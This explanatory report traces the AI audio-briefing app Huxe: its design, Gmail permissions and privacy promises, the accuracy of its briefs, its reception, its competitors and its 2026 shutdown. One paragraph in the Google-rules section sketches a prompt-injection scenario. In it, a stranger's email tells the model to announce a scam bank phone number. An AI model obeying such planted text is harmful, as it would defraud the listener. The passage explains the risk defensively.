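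The alternative is a single model that takes in and produces speech. This is usually faster, but according to the DeepLearning.AI article, such models reasoned less well than text models and gave less sophisticated answers. That was a serious drawback for an app whose listeners mainly wanted more depth.

Martin told O'Reilly in 2025 that delay was among the first things she wanted the model companies to improve. Listeners won't notice that a briefing took ten minutes to prepare overnight, but they will notice a pause in conversation. At AI Engineer's 2025 World's Fair, a speaker named Desai asked the audience to imagine talking to someone who waited a full second before every reply.

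Each stage depends on the one before it, so the delays add up, and a fast voice model can't make up for a slow language model. If, for illustration, transcription takes 0.3 seconds, the language model takes 0.7 seconds to begin its answer and the voice model takes another 0.3 to produce sound, Ana waits 1.3 seconds. She waits longer if the software first pauses to make sure she has finished speaking.

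Ana's question would take longer still, because the answer depends on the traffic in Lisbon. The language model would have to call a tool, which means it writes a request for outside information, the app carries it out, and the model continues once it has the result. Martin wanted models to get better at calling tools and to do it while the voice model was already speaking. A host could then say "let me check the traffic" during the search instead of going silent. In her Tokenomics example, the reply to her interruption seems to have begun with a promise to check the show notes, which would avoid such a silence.

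It is difficult to do well because the voice has to start before the model has determined how the sentence should end. Starting with "Let me check" is safe, but "You should be fine, let me just check" is a mistake if the motorway is closed.

Martin's other request was for a wider range of voices, languages and accents. She said this sounded basic but was hard. Huxe had many voices, but its App Store listing gives English as its only language. The company bought its voices from suppliers, so it could choose and adjust them but could not easily produce an accent that no supplier offered.

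Lorica also asked about running the models on the phone, which would avoid sending requests over a network and could keep the emails on the device. Martin said that small models were improving, but that fitting both a language model and a voice model on a phone was hard enough that most developers would go back to commercial models. A fairly small language model with three billion parameters takes up about 1.5 gigabytes even when heavily compressed. Huxe's whole iPhone app was 92.5 megabytes, so its main models almost certainly ran elsewhere.

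### Compared with Audio Overviews

People often described Huxe as a mobile version of NotebookLM because the two sounded similar. In both, AI hosts talked to each other and the listener could join in. Martin thought the resemblance was partly superficial. She said that NotebookLM made podcasts and that Huxe was "more about creating radio stations".

The largest difference from NotebookLM, whose users supplied their own documents, was that Huxe's software found most of its material itself. This saved listeners work every morning, but they couldn't easily tell what the software had missed. When Martin spoke to TWiT, Huxe did not yet link to its sources, although she expected to add links within about a month.

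Huxe users could also choose the source themselves, as in NotebookLM, by making a station from a single uploaded text. For a DeepCast, the listener chose the question and the software chose the sources.

NotebookLM also makes an Audio Overview only when somebody asks for one. Google's *Generate Audio Overview in NotebookLM* explains that the software makes the recording in the background, so the user can do something else for a few minutes. That wait is acceptable for a document that would take an hour to read, but much less so for a five-minute briefing at breakfast, so Huxe needed to prepare programmes before people asked for them. This meant the company could spend money on briefings nobody played.

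A NotebookLM Audio Overview stays useful for as long as its sources do. A student can replay a recording about a chapter on photosynthesis before an exam, and one recording in a shared notebook can serve a whole class. Ana's Huxe briefing is out of date by the evening, and parts of it are wrong as soon as the airline changes the departure time again. It is also little use to anyone else, because it was written for her. Huxe therefore had to repeat the research, writing and checking every day for every listener.

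## Email access, privacy and accuracy

Huxe needed standing permission to read Ana's mail to prepare her briefing before she woke up. Google grants outside apps this permission without revealing the user's password. The user signs in on Google's own page, sees what access the app is requesting and agrees. Google then issues the app a token, a digital key it can reuse the next morning.

Google offers several levels of access to Gmail and tells developers to choose the narrowest one they need. One level covers only labels and headers, such as the sender and subject line. This would not have been enough for Huxe, because Rui's request for the signed contract was in the body of his message. Read-only access lets an app view a person's messages and settings. Martin did not say which level Huxe requested, but it almost certainly needed at least read-only access to summarise a newsletter.

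None of Google's permission levels limits an app to recent mail or particular senders. Permission to read Ana's 42 new messages would also have covered years of payslips, medical letters and private correspondence. Huxe had no obvious reason to open those, but only its own software and Google's rules prevented it. The permission also exposed people who had never heard of the app. Rui did not agree to anything, and once Huxe supported shared calendars, one person could connect a whole family's appointments.

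### Google's rules for outside apps

Google classes read-only access to Gmail as "restricted", its most tightly controlled category. Its developer policy allows apps that summarize email with AI or use it to track flights, so Huxe's daily brief was an ordinary use of Gmail data. This is the policy as of August 2026, three months after the app closed, and the version Huxe had to follow may have differed in detail.

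Under that policy, an app may use mail only for features its users can see. The developer may not sell the data or use it for advertising, and may train an AI model on it only if the model is personal to that user. Employees may read identifiable messages only if the user has agreed to show them specific ones, or if security or the law requires it. If another company buys the developer, user data may go to the buyer only with the user's explicit consent.

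The advertising rule would have complicated one of Martin's ideas for making money. She told TWiT that Huxe was a "naturally good filter for advertising" because it had a record of what people had listened to, and she imagined the hosts mentioning a discount on cold brew to someone who buys a lot of coffee. Google's policy would have forbidden that advertisement if the information about coffee had come from receipts in Gmail, but the Gmail rules would not have applied if it had come from the stations the listener played. Martin said it was too early for such plans, and the app had no commercials at the time.

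Google also requires developers to encrypt user data and protect against prompt injection, in which a model follows text inside a document as an instruction. Email is an easy route because anyone can send one. For example, a stranger could email Ana a line telling the model to announce that her bank needs her to ring a certain number. She might recognise the scam in her inbox, but most of the clues would be gone if a familiar host read it out between the flight and the weather. Martin did not discuss this risk with TWiT or O'Reilly.

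Before an app with restricted access can open to the public, its developer must send Google a video showing how users grant access and what the app does with it. If the data passes through a server, a Google-approved independent assessor must also examine the system every year, according to Google's *Restricted scope verification*. Google's *Security Assessment* explains that the assessor checks that the app can store data securely and delete it on request. Huxe almost certainly needed this assessment, because its main models did not run on the phone.

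Google does not require an outside assessment for apps that are still in testing and open only to listed users, so some of Huxe's early testers may have connected their inboxes before any outsider had examined the system. Later yearly assessments could establish that Huxe was able to handle mail properly, but not what it did with each message. Google's rules covered only Google accounts, and Huxe also accepted Outlook accounts.

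### Huxe's promises

Martin told O'Reilly in mid-2025 that Huxe would not train on users' data, which had also been NotebookLM's policy. It would use what people shared to improve their own experience, and would base each person's recommendations only on that person's use of the app. She admitted that this made it harder to build a good product. Without pooled listening records, Huxe could not recommend to new users what similar people had enjoyed.

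She also said that the company chose models whose suppliers did not train on the data it sent, and that it passed on as little as possible from the context layer. These were sensible choices, but a supplier can keep a message without training on it, for example to investigate abuse. Martin wouldn't name the suppliers, so users could not look up their terms. Huxe also used several models and had switched many times, so the promise had to hold for every supplier, including whoever supplied the voices, because Ana's finished script contained Rui's name and his request for the contract.

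Google makes similar promises about Gemini, the AI assistant built into Gmail. Google's *Here’s how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) states that the company does not train its foundational models on personal emails and that Gemini does not retain data after a task. The wording is close to Martin's, but Gmail users are relying on a company that already holds their mail, while Huxe's users also had to trust Huxe and its suppliers.

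Huxe's request for access to email and calendars put some people off, at least for a while. Regis Arzu, a consultant who writes for leaders of non-profit organisations, recommended the app in Monday Motivational Minute's *The Toilet Paper of AI tools (you'll get it)* in December 2025. He had waited a month before connecting his email and calendar, then found that it "completely changed my experience for the better". He told his readers to connect theirs only if they felt comfortable. Arzu is one enthusiastic user, but his experience points to a problem with the setup, which asked for the app's most sensitive permission before people knew whether the app was any good.

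Martin was more cautious about the microphone. Smart speakers listen constantly for a wake word, and she assumed they probably logged some of what they heard. Huxe users had to turn the app on, which she called clunky. She wanted to find out whether people would accept something "more ambiently on", but thought a company that moved too fast would creep them out.

### What the company stored

Accounts of what user data Huxe kept appear to conflict. TWiT's *Can AI Curate Your Perfect Daily Briefing?*, a web summary of Martin's October 2025 interview, reports that the app did not "store or permanently keep your personal data". A few months earlier, Martin had told O'Reilly that the company stored each user's context. Huxe's closing notice promised to delete all user data, which suggests that it held some.

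Most of the conflict comes from the summary, which TWiT marks as "AI-created, human-edited". In the interview, Martin said "we don't actually store your email or your calendar data" and that the app read them in real time. She did not extend this to all personal data. AI also produced the transcript, but a transcription error is unlikely to have turned a general promise into such a specific one. Huxe could have discarded the mail after reading it and still kept people's account details, chosen topics and listening history, which it would then have had to delete when it closed.

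The App Store listing fits this account but doesn't prove it. In it, the company declared that it might collect contact information, user content, identifiers, usage data and diagnostics, and link them to a user's identity. "User content" could mean emails, the text people uploaded for a station, or the questions they asked the hosts. The listing links to a privacy policy, and Google requires one. That policy should have been more specific, but it is hard to find now that the app has closed.

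It is less clear what happened to the material Huxe made from the mail. A script with the line "Rui has moved the 4.30 meeting" contains the important part of his message, even if the message itself is gone. Huxe probably prepared briefs in advance, in which case it had to keep the script or the audio until Ana pressed play. It also kept a record of what she had heard.

Google's rules for Android apps treat data as "ephemeral" if an app holds it only in memory and for no longer than a specific request requires. Google gives the example of a weather app that uses a person's location once and then discards it. Data used to build a profile of the user doesn't qualify. By this standard, if an app deleted Rui's email but kept a note in Ana's profile that she was meeting him in Lisbon, the data would not count as ephemeral.

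Huxe's App Store declaration lists user content but not location, although the app asked for location. If Apple applies a similar test, the company may have used locations briefly and kept some content for longer. It may also have filled in the form carelessly.

Huxe most likely kept some of what it learned from emails, at least for a time, but not copies of the emails themselves. This is consistent with both of Martin's interviews, the App Store declaration and the closing notice. A stricter arrangement, in which the company deleted each brief soon after playing it and kept only topics and listening history, is also consistent with them. If Huxe had archived whole inboxes, Martin's statement to TWiT would have been false, and there is no evidence of that.

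### False statements and missing messages

Users also had to trust the brief to be accurate. It could state something false, such as that Rui's meeting was at 3.30, or leave out his message.

After Martin left the TWiT recording, Martineau said that she wouldn't use the app for anything related to her main work, because language models' errors are hard to spot unless the listener already knows the answer. Laporte replied that he had heard nothing false so far, which is weak evidence for the same reason. Jarvis suggested that Huxe would be grounded in its sources, like NotebookLM, but Martineau pointed out that Martin's own token-price station relied on web searches, so nobody had chosen its sources in advance.

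Still, a listener can question a false statement. If Ana remembers that her plane lands at 3.30, a meeting at the same time will sound wrong, and she can open Rui's message to check. If the brief leaves his message out, it will sound complete to her. Knowing the subject well doesn't help her notice the omission, because she doesn't know that he wrote.

Some omissions are necessary, because a five-minute brief has to leave out most of an inbox. The software must predict which messages matter. The father who listened to a station about his child's school instead of checking his email relied on that prediction every day. If it was wrong, he might not find out until he had missed a school event.

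The only sure way to catch an omission is to look through the inbox, which takes about as long as it would have without the brief. In an invented example, Ana spends ten seconds on each of her 42 emails, or seven minutes in all. She listens to the brief while brushing her teeth, so it takes no extra time. It mentions three messages and, on one morning in fifty, leaves out something important. The example assumes that Ana never overlooks anything herself, though a real reader sometimes would.

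| Ana's habit | Minutes spent on email each morning | Important messages missed in 250 mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox only | 7 | 0 |
| Brief only | 0 | 5 |
| Brief, then the other 39 emails | 6.5 | 0 |

If she checks every day, the brief saves her thirty seconds. If she never checks, it saves her about 29 hours over the 250 mornings, but she misses five important messages, which is almost six hours saved for each one. That is worthwhile if the message is a lunch invitation, but not if it is a job offer that expires at noon.

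Ana can't weigh this up properly because she doesn't know the failure rate. If she checked one morning in five, she would expect to find one omission in 50 checks, but there is a 36 per cent chance that she would find none and conclude that the brief was reliable.

Huxe is much more worthwhile for material that people would otherwise ignore, because they learn more from a summary that leaves out half of a newsletter than from not opening it. Martineau thought she might use it for newsletters unrelated to work.

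### Checks and source links

Huxe's checks for factual errors, outdated information and conflicting sources dealt mainly with false statements and suited news better than email. Software can compare several articles about an auction, but Rui's message is probably the only source for the new location of his meeting. A checking model could compare the script with the message and catch a wrong time. To catch an omission, it would have to reread the whole inbox and judge again what mattered to Ana, and Martin did not describe such a step.

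She did mention that presenting several perspectives in audio has a drawback, because "you kind of have to listen to the whole thing" to hear them all. A reader can see that an article has a second half, but a listener who stops partway, for example after brushing their teeth, may hear only one side of an argument even if the full script is balanced.

In October 2025, Martin was promising source links, which had missed the September release because the company did not yet have them in a form clean enough to open with a single tap. She said users would want them to follow up an argument, and that they were the first step in crediting the people whose work Huxe used. The company's later homepage text doesn't mention links, so it is unclear whether Huxe ever added them. Links would have helped users check a doubtful claim more quickly, but would not have shown them stories the hosts never mentioned.

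### The Washington Post's AI podcasts

Huxe did not publish an error rate. The best figures for a similar product come from the Washington Post, which launched Your Personal Podcast in its app in December 2025. The software chose Post articles based on a person's reading history, and listeners could change the topics and AI hosts, according to an NPR article on OPB's site. One language model wrote the script, and a second checked it.

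Tani (2025), in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, reported for the news site Semafor that within 48 hours people at the newspaper had found mispronunciations, invented quotations and quotations attributed to the wrong person. The hosts also added commentary, sometimes presenting a source's opinion as the newspaper's own. The second model had failed to detect these errors.

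A few days later, Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, described tests the Post had run before the launch. In three rounds, testers judged whether each script was publishable, and between 68 and 84 per cent failed. The internal review concluded that more small prompt changes were unlikely to help much "without introducing more risk". The product team recommended releasing the podcasts anyway, with a label warning of errors. A spokesperson said the product was in beta and that testing it with users was a normal part of development.

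The failure rate may overstate how flawed the scripts were. The Post told its testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, to collect as many problems as possible, and one bad sentence could be enough. If each script had twenty sentences, and each sentence had an independent 6 per cent chance of containing a problem, 71 per cent of scripts would fail even though 94 per cent of sentences were fine. These numbers are hypothetical, since Tani does not report how many faults the testers found in each script.

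The results cannot be applied to Huxe, which had its own prompts and scripts and may have used different models. Huxe also drew on web searches, which leave more room for error than a newspaper's own finished articles. But reading out an appointment time is easier than summarising a court case. The testers also applied a newspaper's publication standards, whereas someone listening to a summary of their own calendar might not mind a mispronounced name.

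The Post's experience shows that having a second model check the first is not enough to make a script reliable. This matters because Huxe also relied on an automated check. The newspaper told its app's listeners to verify what they heard against the articles, which takes time, as it does for Ana.

Jane Rosenzweig, a writer on technology, had a complaint that bears on Martin's point about hearing a programme to the end. According to Futurism's *Post Waste*, she heard the hosts announce that they would discuss "whether or not people with intellectual disabilities should be executed" and give no context until later. Holding back information helped make Audio Overviews entertaining, but in a news briefing it can badly mislead a listener who switches off early about the story.

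### Filter bubbles

A personalised feed can also create a filter bubble by leaving out subjects that don't match a person's known preferences. Lorica asked Martin how Huxe would prevent this. According to O'Reilly's summary, Martin replied, "We've seen what these feeds can do to us," and said she did not yet know the correct formula. She thought that choosing items by relevance was "probably enough", and expected to test this as the app offered more personal material.

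The answer was honest, but selecting by relevance still involves an editorial decision, because somebody has to define relevance. A definition based on what people have played before will favour similar material. Including several perspectives, as Huxe does, could make a story about offshore wind more balanced, but it would not tell Ana about an election she had never shown any interest in.

People in the news business disagree about how much this bothers audiences. Craig Robertson, who studies journalism at the Reuters Institute, told Tani that "news and personalization do not go together", because people worry about missing important stories. A senior product manager at a rival of the Post said personalisation is among the features users request most. Both may be right, since people can want a personalised feed and still worry about what it leaves out.

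Huxe limited the problem in some ways. The daily brief included general news, and anyone who chose the libertarian station on Discord knew its political slant. The feed was riskier because the software chose the content and listeners could not see what it had rejected. Even so, Ana would probably hear about a major election from a colleague or another app, but nobody else was going to tell her that Rui had moved the meeting.

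## Reception and competition, June 2025 to May 2026

Huxe opened to everyone in September 2025 with $4.6 million from investors, a figure Laporte gave when he interviewed Martin for TWiT. He named only one investor, Jeff Dean. AI Engineer's profile of the company gives about the same total as of Huxe's shutdown in May 2026, so Huxe probably raised no second round, or at least never announced one.

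Most reviewers and most people who rated the app in the app stores liked it. It is much harder to tell how many people were still listening a month later. Over the same period, several larger companies released their own briefings to people who already used their apps.

### A free app

Huxe's September 2025 terms described the app as free to download and use, and the App Store still listed it as free in March 2026. IoT For All's *The AI News App That Talks to You—and Listens Too*, a newsletter review from about the end of October 2025, found no advertisements or paid tier but predicted that the company would eventually start making money from the app.

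Martin was putting off charging for Huxe until she knew more about how people used it. An app like this might offer a set number of free listens before asking people to pay, but she told TWiT that she hadn't known "what the minimum number of listens was". A limit that was too low would have stopped people before they began talking to the hosts.

She imagined personalised advertising in which a business would supply only the facts about its product and the software would write the advertisement on the spot. This would save the business the cost of making one, but her cold-brew discount applied only in Palo Alto, and such narrow targeting needs a very large audience. Huxe had perhaps 40,000 installations at the end of 2025, so very few of its users could have been cold-brew drinkers listening in Palo Alto on a given morning.

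Every listener cost the company money, mainly for tokens. If, for illustration, one person's audio cost ten cents a day to make, 2,500 daily listeners would cost about $91,000 a year and 25,000 would cost about $910,000, excluding salaries. An ordinary podcast costs about the same to make for either audience. As long as Huxe charged nothing and sold no advertisements, a larger audience would only have used up its money faster.

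### Downloads and ratings

The only audience figure Martin gave TWiT was the size of the Discord group. She said people had favourite kinds of station, such as sport, finance or cryptocurrency, but she had not looked up how many stations existed. The best numbers come from the app stores and AppGoblin, an app-tracking service.

| Date | Version | Installations to date | Ratings | Average out of 5 |
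|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2025 | Android | 2,900 | 0 | None yet |
| 21 December 2025 | Android | 29,000 | 511 | 4.49 |
| January 2026 | iPhone | 5,500 to 11,100 (estimate) | 111 | 4.42 |
| 2 March 2026 | iPhone | No figure | 269 | 4.6 |

Android installations rose tenfold between July and December, but most of the growth came early. Huxe gained an average of about 1,100 Android installations a week over the 23 weeks and about 350 a week in the last four, which AppGoblin classed as below-average growth. Many people probably installed the app around the September launch, when it was in the news. After that, either few users recommended it or their recommendations persuaded few others.

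AppGoblin's estimate of iPhone installations is exactly 50 to 100 for each of the 111 ratings, so the service apparently multiplied the ratings, which is weaker evidence than a count of downloads. The multiplier is reasonable, since the Android version had about 57 installations per rating. The same range gives roughly 13,000 to 27,000 iPhone installations for the 269 ratings in March. If Android installations continued at their December pace, the two versions together had reached roughly 45,000 to 60,000 installations by March.

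That calculation assumes that iPhone users kept rating the app at the same rate, which may be wrong. The number of iPhone ratings more than doubled between January and March. Huxe may have had a burst of new users or started asking existing ones for ratings. Apple also shows separate ratings for each country, so the two counts may not cover the same people.

The ratings were good. Of the 500 Android ratings that AppGoblin breaks down by stars, 362 gave the app five stars and 18 gave it one. They show that some people liked Huxe when they rated it, but not whether those people kept using it. Fewer than 2% of Android installations led to a rating. People who lose interest in an app usually stop opening it, and few go back to the store to lower their score, so the average can stay high even if most users leave.

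Installation totals have a similar limitation because they include everyone who has since deleted the app. To measure retention, the company would have had to count how many of the people who joined in, say, the first week of October listened in the first week of November. Martin said people interacted more over time, which implies she had some records of this kind, but she gave no retention figures.

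Android ratings offer weak evidence that some people kept using Huxe. AppGoblin recorded 181 new ratings in the four weeks to 21 December, more than a third of the total, although only about 5 per cent of installations came in those weeks. At the earlier rate of ratings per installation, the new users would have left about 17. Many of the other ratings may have come from people who had installed Huxe months before and still opened it, perhaps after the app prompted them for a rating. However, the app may instead have begun prompting new users on their first day, in which case the increase would not be evidence of retention.

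Similarweb, which estimates website and app use, comes closer to measuring activity because it ranks apps by combining current installations with active users over 28 days. On 2 December 2025, it ranked Huxe 1,314th among Android productivity apps in the United States and gave it no rank across all categories. This suggests a small active audience, but a rank can't be converted into a number of listeners.

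Similarweb's data on Huxe may also be thin. Its list of apps likely to share Huxe's users includes a mental-health support service and an app called Be Ceremonial, neither of which has much to do with news or email. A separate list, of apps that Huxe's users had on their phones, is more plausible. NotebookLM comes first in its largest group, followed by an AI email app. If that list is right, many of Huxe's users already knew the founders' earlier product, and would have been easier to attract and more forgiving than the average commuter Martin had in mind.

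### What reviewers found

IoT For All's reviewer found the calendar summaries more useful than the email summaries. A calendar is "usually signal, not noise", because people add most of its entries on purpose, whereas anyone can send an email. The hosts sometimes picked out newsletters or promotions the reviewer didn't want to hear about. The reviewer doesn't say how many mornings the test lasted.

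Others were happier with how Huxe handled email. Arzu, the consultant who waited a month before connecting his inbox, thought that connecting it greatly improved the app, and a daily user on Slashdot said that Huxe summarised his mail very well. These opinions can all be accurate, since the result depended on the inbox. Tastes also differed, and Huxe could not have told from a newsletter alone whether a user wanted to hear it. Martineau was interested in the app because it might read her newsletters to her, while IoT For All's reviewer counted some newsletters among the app's mistakes.

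The reviewer's other complaint was limited control over news sources, presumably in the daily brief and the feed, since users could choose the exact sites for stations they made themselves. But the reviewer was impressed by DeepCasts, which gave quick overviews of subjects a person might otherwise look up on Wikipedia, such as quantum computing, and thought the weather reports sounded almost charmingly human.

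The Slashdot user, who gave his name as Michael M., had the most experience using Huxe in the setting Martin designed it for. In his review on Slashdot's *Huxe Description*, last edited on 31 December 2025, he wrote that he worked in IT, used the app daily and drove about 45 minutes each way to work. He compared it to "two friends telling you something they've recently learned" and said few things impressed him these days.

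He had trouble playing Huxe in the car, where he usually ended up with two of Huxe, his podcast app and the radio playing at once. He pleaded with the company to support Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's display. Huxe did add support for CarPlay, the iPhone equivalent, although AppGoblin's figures suggest that most of its users had Android phones. Laporte had also advised TWiT's audience to choose the iPhone version if they could, because it seemed more capable and stable, so most users may have had the worse version of the app.

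When AppGoblin checked around the turn of the year, neither version had received an update since 12 November. The company could improve the scripts and voices on its servers without an app update, but it would have needed one to fix Michael M.'s problem.

Laporte, who spent 40 years in radio, had a mixed reaction. He thought the company had found something people really wanted, and told Martin that if he were still in radio he would be very worried. But after she left, he admitted that he found listening to AI voices "a little cringy", as he had with NotebookLM. He had not connected an inbox, so he was judging the stations and not the daily brief.

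Laporte, who talks for a living, just wanted to listen to the app, whereas Jarvis wanted to ask it questions. Jarvis could imagine Huxe explaining the dozen or so research papers he adds to the show's notes each week, many of which he doesn't fully understand. For his own research he would still read, because he needs to underline passages, go back to them and cite them.

Liberatore praised the natural voices and said their rhythm reminded him of radio, but his article mostly describes the features and does not describe using them over several days. According to Trend Hunter, the ZDNET reviewer heard two hosts go through upcoming events, local weather and emails. Trend Hunter called the programme short but did not give its length.

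IoT For All, Liberatore and Michael M. didn't time the daily brief either, so the five-minute length in the App Store listing is still only the company's claim. Five minutes suits a short routine like brushing teeth, but Michael M.'s drive to work took 45. For the other 40 minutes he would have needed the feed or a station, and because neither depended on his inbox, Huxe was competing there with the podcasts he already followed.

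### Briefings from larger companies

News publishers began to offer AI audio at about the same time as Huxe. Business Insider and Time launched spoken briefings on their main stories in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *Yahoo launches afternoon audio digest powered by AI*. News companies had made short bulletins for Amazon's Alexa years earlier, but AI made the format cheaper and easier to produce.

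OpenAI's Pulse, a ChatGPT feature, was closer to Huxe in purpose. The Bankless podcast episode *We Interviewed The Team Behind ChatGPT's #1 Feature* (7 October 2025) describes it as the part of ChatGPT that "quietly preps your day while you sleep". Like Huxe, it prepared material in advance, so the user didn't have to start the conversation.

The two guests on the podcast, Christina Kaplan and Samir Ahmed, led OpenAI's work on memory and personalisation. One of the hosts called memory and personalisation "the most valuable moat that's ever been discovered in AI", meaning an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. The advantage was real, though the host's description of it was enthusiastic. Someone who had talked to ChatGPT for a year had already told it a good deal about their work and interests, while Huxe started with no information about a new user and had to ask for access to their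 inbox.

Martin discussed another grievance with the technology journalist Alex Heath and his co-host that autumn. In *Building the Star Trek computer with Huxe's Raiza Martin*, Heath lists "what it feels like to have your branding copied by ChatGPT" among the episode's subjects. The wording is the podcast's, and it does not specify whether the resemblance was in a name, a logo or the look of the app. Even a coincidental resemblance would have been a nuisance for a company that few people had heard of, because newcomers would probably have assumed that Huxe was the imitator.

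In late 2025, Yahoo launched Your Daily Digest, an afternoon programme in its news app in the United States. It followed a morning edition from earlier in the year. The digest was available on weekdays between noon and 5 p.m., lasted six to eight minutes and covered the main stories in the three categories each person read most, such as entertainment or current events. Yahoo planned to add an evening edition and later make money from the format.

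Yahoo personalised its digest much less than Huxe did, which probably made it far cheaper to produce. If the app had ten categories, for example, Yahoo could make ten segments a day and give each listener the three that suited them. Ten segments make 120 different sets of three, so most people would feel they had their own programme. Shared segments would not have worked for a daily brief about one person's email.

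Yahoo also had an easier time with sources. Kat Downs Mulder, who runs Yahoo News, told Axios that the company tied the AI closely to specific articles from its own reporters and its partners, then applied quality checks. Yahoo therefore knew where each story came from and had an arrangement with its publisher, though this didn't guarantee accuracy. Huxe relied on web search for many of its programmes. In October 2025, Martin said that Huxe first had to prove the app was interesting enough, and that no journalists had yet complained to her about the use of their work. A larger audience would probably have brought complaints.

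The Washington Post's personalised podcasts followed in December. Listeners could not interrupt them at launch, but Bailey Kattleman, the newspaper's head of product and design, told NPR that they would be able to ask follow-up questions in "an upcoming release". Interruption had been one of the clearest differences between Huxe and a news briefing, and the Post was now planning a similar feature.

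Google's product was also becoming more like Huxe. NotebookLM had gained a search tool, so users no longer needed to supply their own sources. Ed Baig tried it for AARP's *Want to Simplify How You Digest Meaty Topics?*, a 2026 advice column for older readers. He asked for an idiot-proof way to start a garden in northern New Jersey. The software searched for material, he imported ten sources, and about twelve minutes later he had a 22-minute conversation between two hosts.

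This was much the same service as a DeepCast, and Google offered it free up to a usage limit. Huxe was still faster. IoT For All's reviewer wrote that DeepCasts appeared instantly, which suggests a wait of seconds rather than minutes. Someone with a passing question about interest rates would probably prefer Huxe, while Baig, who was planning a garden, could wait for something longer.

Huxe's closest competitor was also the last to appear. On 21 May 2026, Drecksler (2026) reported in *Spotify launches Studio desktop app with AI agent that creates personal podcasts* that Spotify had released a separate desktop app called Studio by Spotify Labs. Users could ask it for a podcast based on their email, calendar and travel bookings, and it could also search the web. It saved each podcast privately in the user's Spotify library. Drecksler still listed Huxe among Studio's rivals, although Huxe also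 announced its shutdown on 21 May.

Spotify's example was a daily audio brief for a road trip through Italy. It would go through the day's plans, suggest somewhere memorable for dinner near that night's stop and finish by recommending a podcast for the drive. As the podcast recommendation shows, Spotify could use the brief to get subscribers to listen to more of its catalogue, whereas Huxe had to make money from the brief itself, by charging for it or selling advertisements.

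Most people could not yet use Studio, though. Spotify released it as a research preview for selected adults in more than 20 markets, and AARP reported that it would initially be for premium subscribers. It also ran on a computer, which made it inconvenient to start a programme while getting dressed. Saving the programmes to the user's library may have solved this, if people could then play them on their phones.

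Drecksler's list of rivals also included Adobe, which had added podcast-style document summaries to Acrobat for some paying customers, and ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices to other developers. Huxe bought its voices from outside companies, so a supplier could become a competitor. A company that makes its own voices can produce the same programme without paying a supplier's markup.

The table compares Huxe with the audio products for which the main details are known.

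| Product | Uses the person's email | Uses the person's calendar | Listener can interrupt | Existing users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxe | Yes | Yes | Yes | None before launch |
| NotebookLM's Audio Overviews | Only if the user supplies it as a source | Only if the user supplies it as a source | Yes, since December 2024 | Millions by October 2024 |
| Yahoo's Your Daily Digest | No | No | Not announced | Readers of the Yahoo News app |
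| The Washington Post's podcasts | No | No | Planned in December 2025 | Readers of the newspaper's app |
| Spotify's Studio | Yes | Yes | Not announced | Spotify's subscribers |

Until Studio appeared, Huxe was the only one of these products that turned a person's email and calendar into a programme without needing the person to supply them each time. Huxe had launched publicly about eight months before Studio appeared.

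The last column was harder for Huxe to match. Yahoo could show its digest to people who had already opened the news app, while Huxe had to persuade new users to install an app and give it access to their mail. NotebookLM had more than 30 million users by July 2026. If one in a thousand of them tried a new feature, that would be 30,000 people, slightly more than Huxe's total Android installations by the end of 2025.

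## Shutdown and the agreement with Apple, May to October 2026

Huxe announced on 21 May 2026 that it was closing. It withdrew the app from Apple's and Google's stores that day, but installed copies kept working until 10 a.m. Pacific time on 28 May. After that, the features stopped working and the audio no longer played, although the app stayed on users' phones until they removed it. Huxe promised to delete all user data from its systems on 29 May.

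The notice gave no reason for the shutdown except that the team was "moving on to new things" and would stop developing the product. It thanked users for their suggestions and for telling friends, and didn't mention Apple. It offered no way to export anything, so users who had spent months adjusting a station had seven days to copy down its sources.

The deletion promise covered only "our systems", so it did not cover anything the suppliers of Huxe's language and voice models had kept.

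The founders did not explain the decision. Based on what is known about the app and its market, the main possible causes are competition from larger companies, users' reluctance to connect an inbox, unreliable briefs, poor audio and the lack of revenue.

### Competition from larger companies

Nico blamed competition, writing in *Turned Into A Feature* that Huxe shut down "the week Spotify copied their idea". Spotify's Studio, which makes podcasts from a user's email and calendar, did come out that week. But the founders had to decide to shut down, tell their investors and plan the deletion of everyone's data, which they are unlikely to have done in a day or two. They might have heard about Studio in advance, though there is no evidence of this. "Copied" is also doubtful, since several companies were working on spoken briefings by then.

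The argument is stronger if it covers OpenAI, Google and Spotify together, because by spring 2026 an investor considering Huxe could see that all three were making something similar for their existing users. Huxe's growth had also slowed by December 2025, long before Studio appeared. Competition might have caused that slowdown, but so might the end of the launch publicity.

The best test would be to find out what people did after they stopped using Huxe, but nobody has published figures on this. If they moved to ChatGPT or NotebookLM, the larger companies probably took Huxe's audience. If most went back to reading their email, the problem was the product or the habit it depended on.

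Independent podcast apps were having similar trouble. Their share of podcast downloads in the United Kingdom fell from 38 per cent in 2024 to 36 per cent in 2025 and 31 per cent in 2026, according to Podnews' *Maple Media buys the indie Castro app* (2026). Huxe made its own programmes instead of playing other people's, but it competed for the same listening time, and its potential listeners had the same reason to stay with an app they already had. The figures show only shares in one country, so independent apps may not have lost listeners overall.

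In October 2026, Maple Media, which had already bought three of these independent apps, bought a fourth, Castro. Huxe either did not find a buyer like this or did not look for one. An ordinary podcast app is fairly cheap to run because it plays files that other people have made. Huxe had to pay to make every programme, so a new owner would have taken on costs that rose with the audience.

### Inboxes, errors and voices

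Huxe's daily brief needed access to email, which some people hesitated to give. Arzu, the consultant, waited a month to connect his account, and most people don't give a free app that long. Anyone who left before connecting their email would have judged Huxe without trying the feature that most distinguished it from other audio apps.

However, Martin said the brief's popularity had surprised her, so a fair number of people must have connected an inbox, and those who didn't could still listen to stations. The percentage of new users who connected an email account would be the most useful figure. The company probably had it, since Martin watched how many people completed the setup, but she didn't give it in her interviews with O'Reilly and TWiT.

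Spotify requested the same access for Studio, which suggests that it expected enough people to agree. However, it was asking people who already had Spotify accounts and often paid it every month. They might well have refused the same request from a startup they had just heard of.

Unreliable briefs are a less convincing explanation, because a mistake drives people away only if they notice it. If Huxe had left out Rui's message about the meeting, Ana might have gone to the wrong office and blamed Rui for not telling her. The faults that reviewers did notice were milder, such as hosts reading out unwanted promotions. The Washington Post released its AI podcasts even though most of the scripts had failed its own tests, so a company can keep an unreliable audio product going, although the Post also had a newspaper to sell and Huxe had only its app.

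The iPhone version's ratings were still high in March 2026, which makes poor reliability a less likely explanation. However, the ratings leave out people who stopped using the app without rating it.

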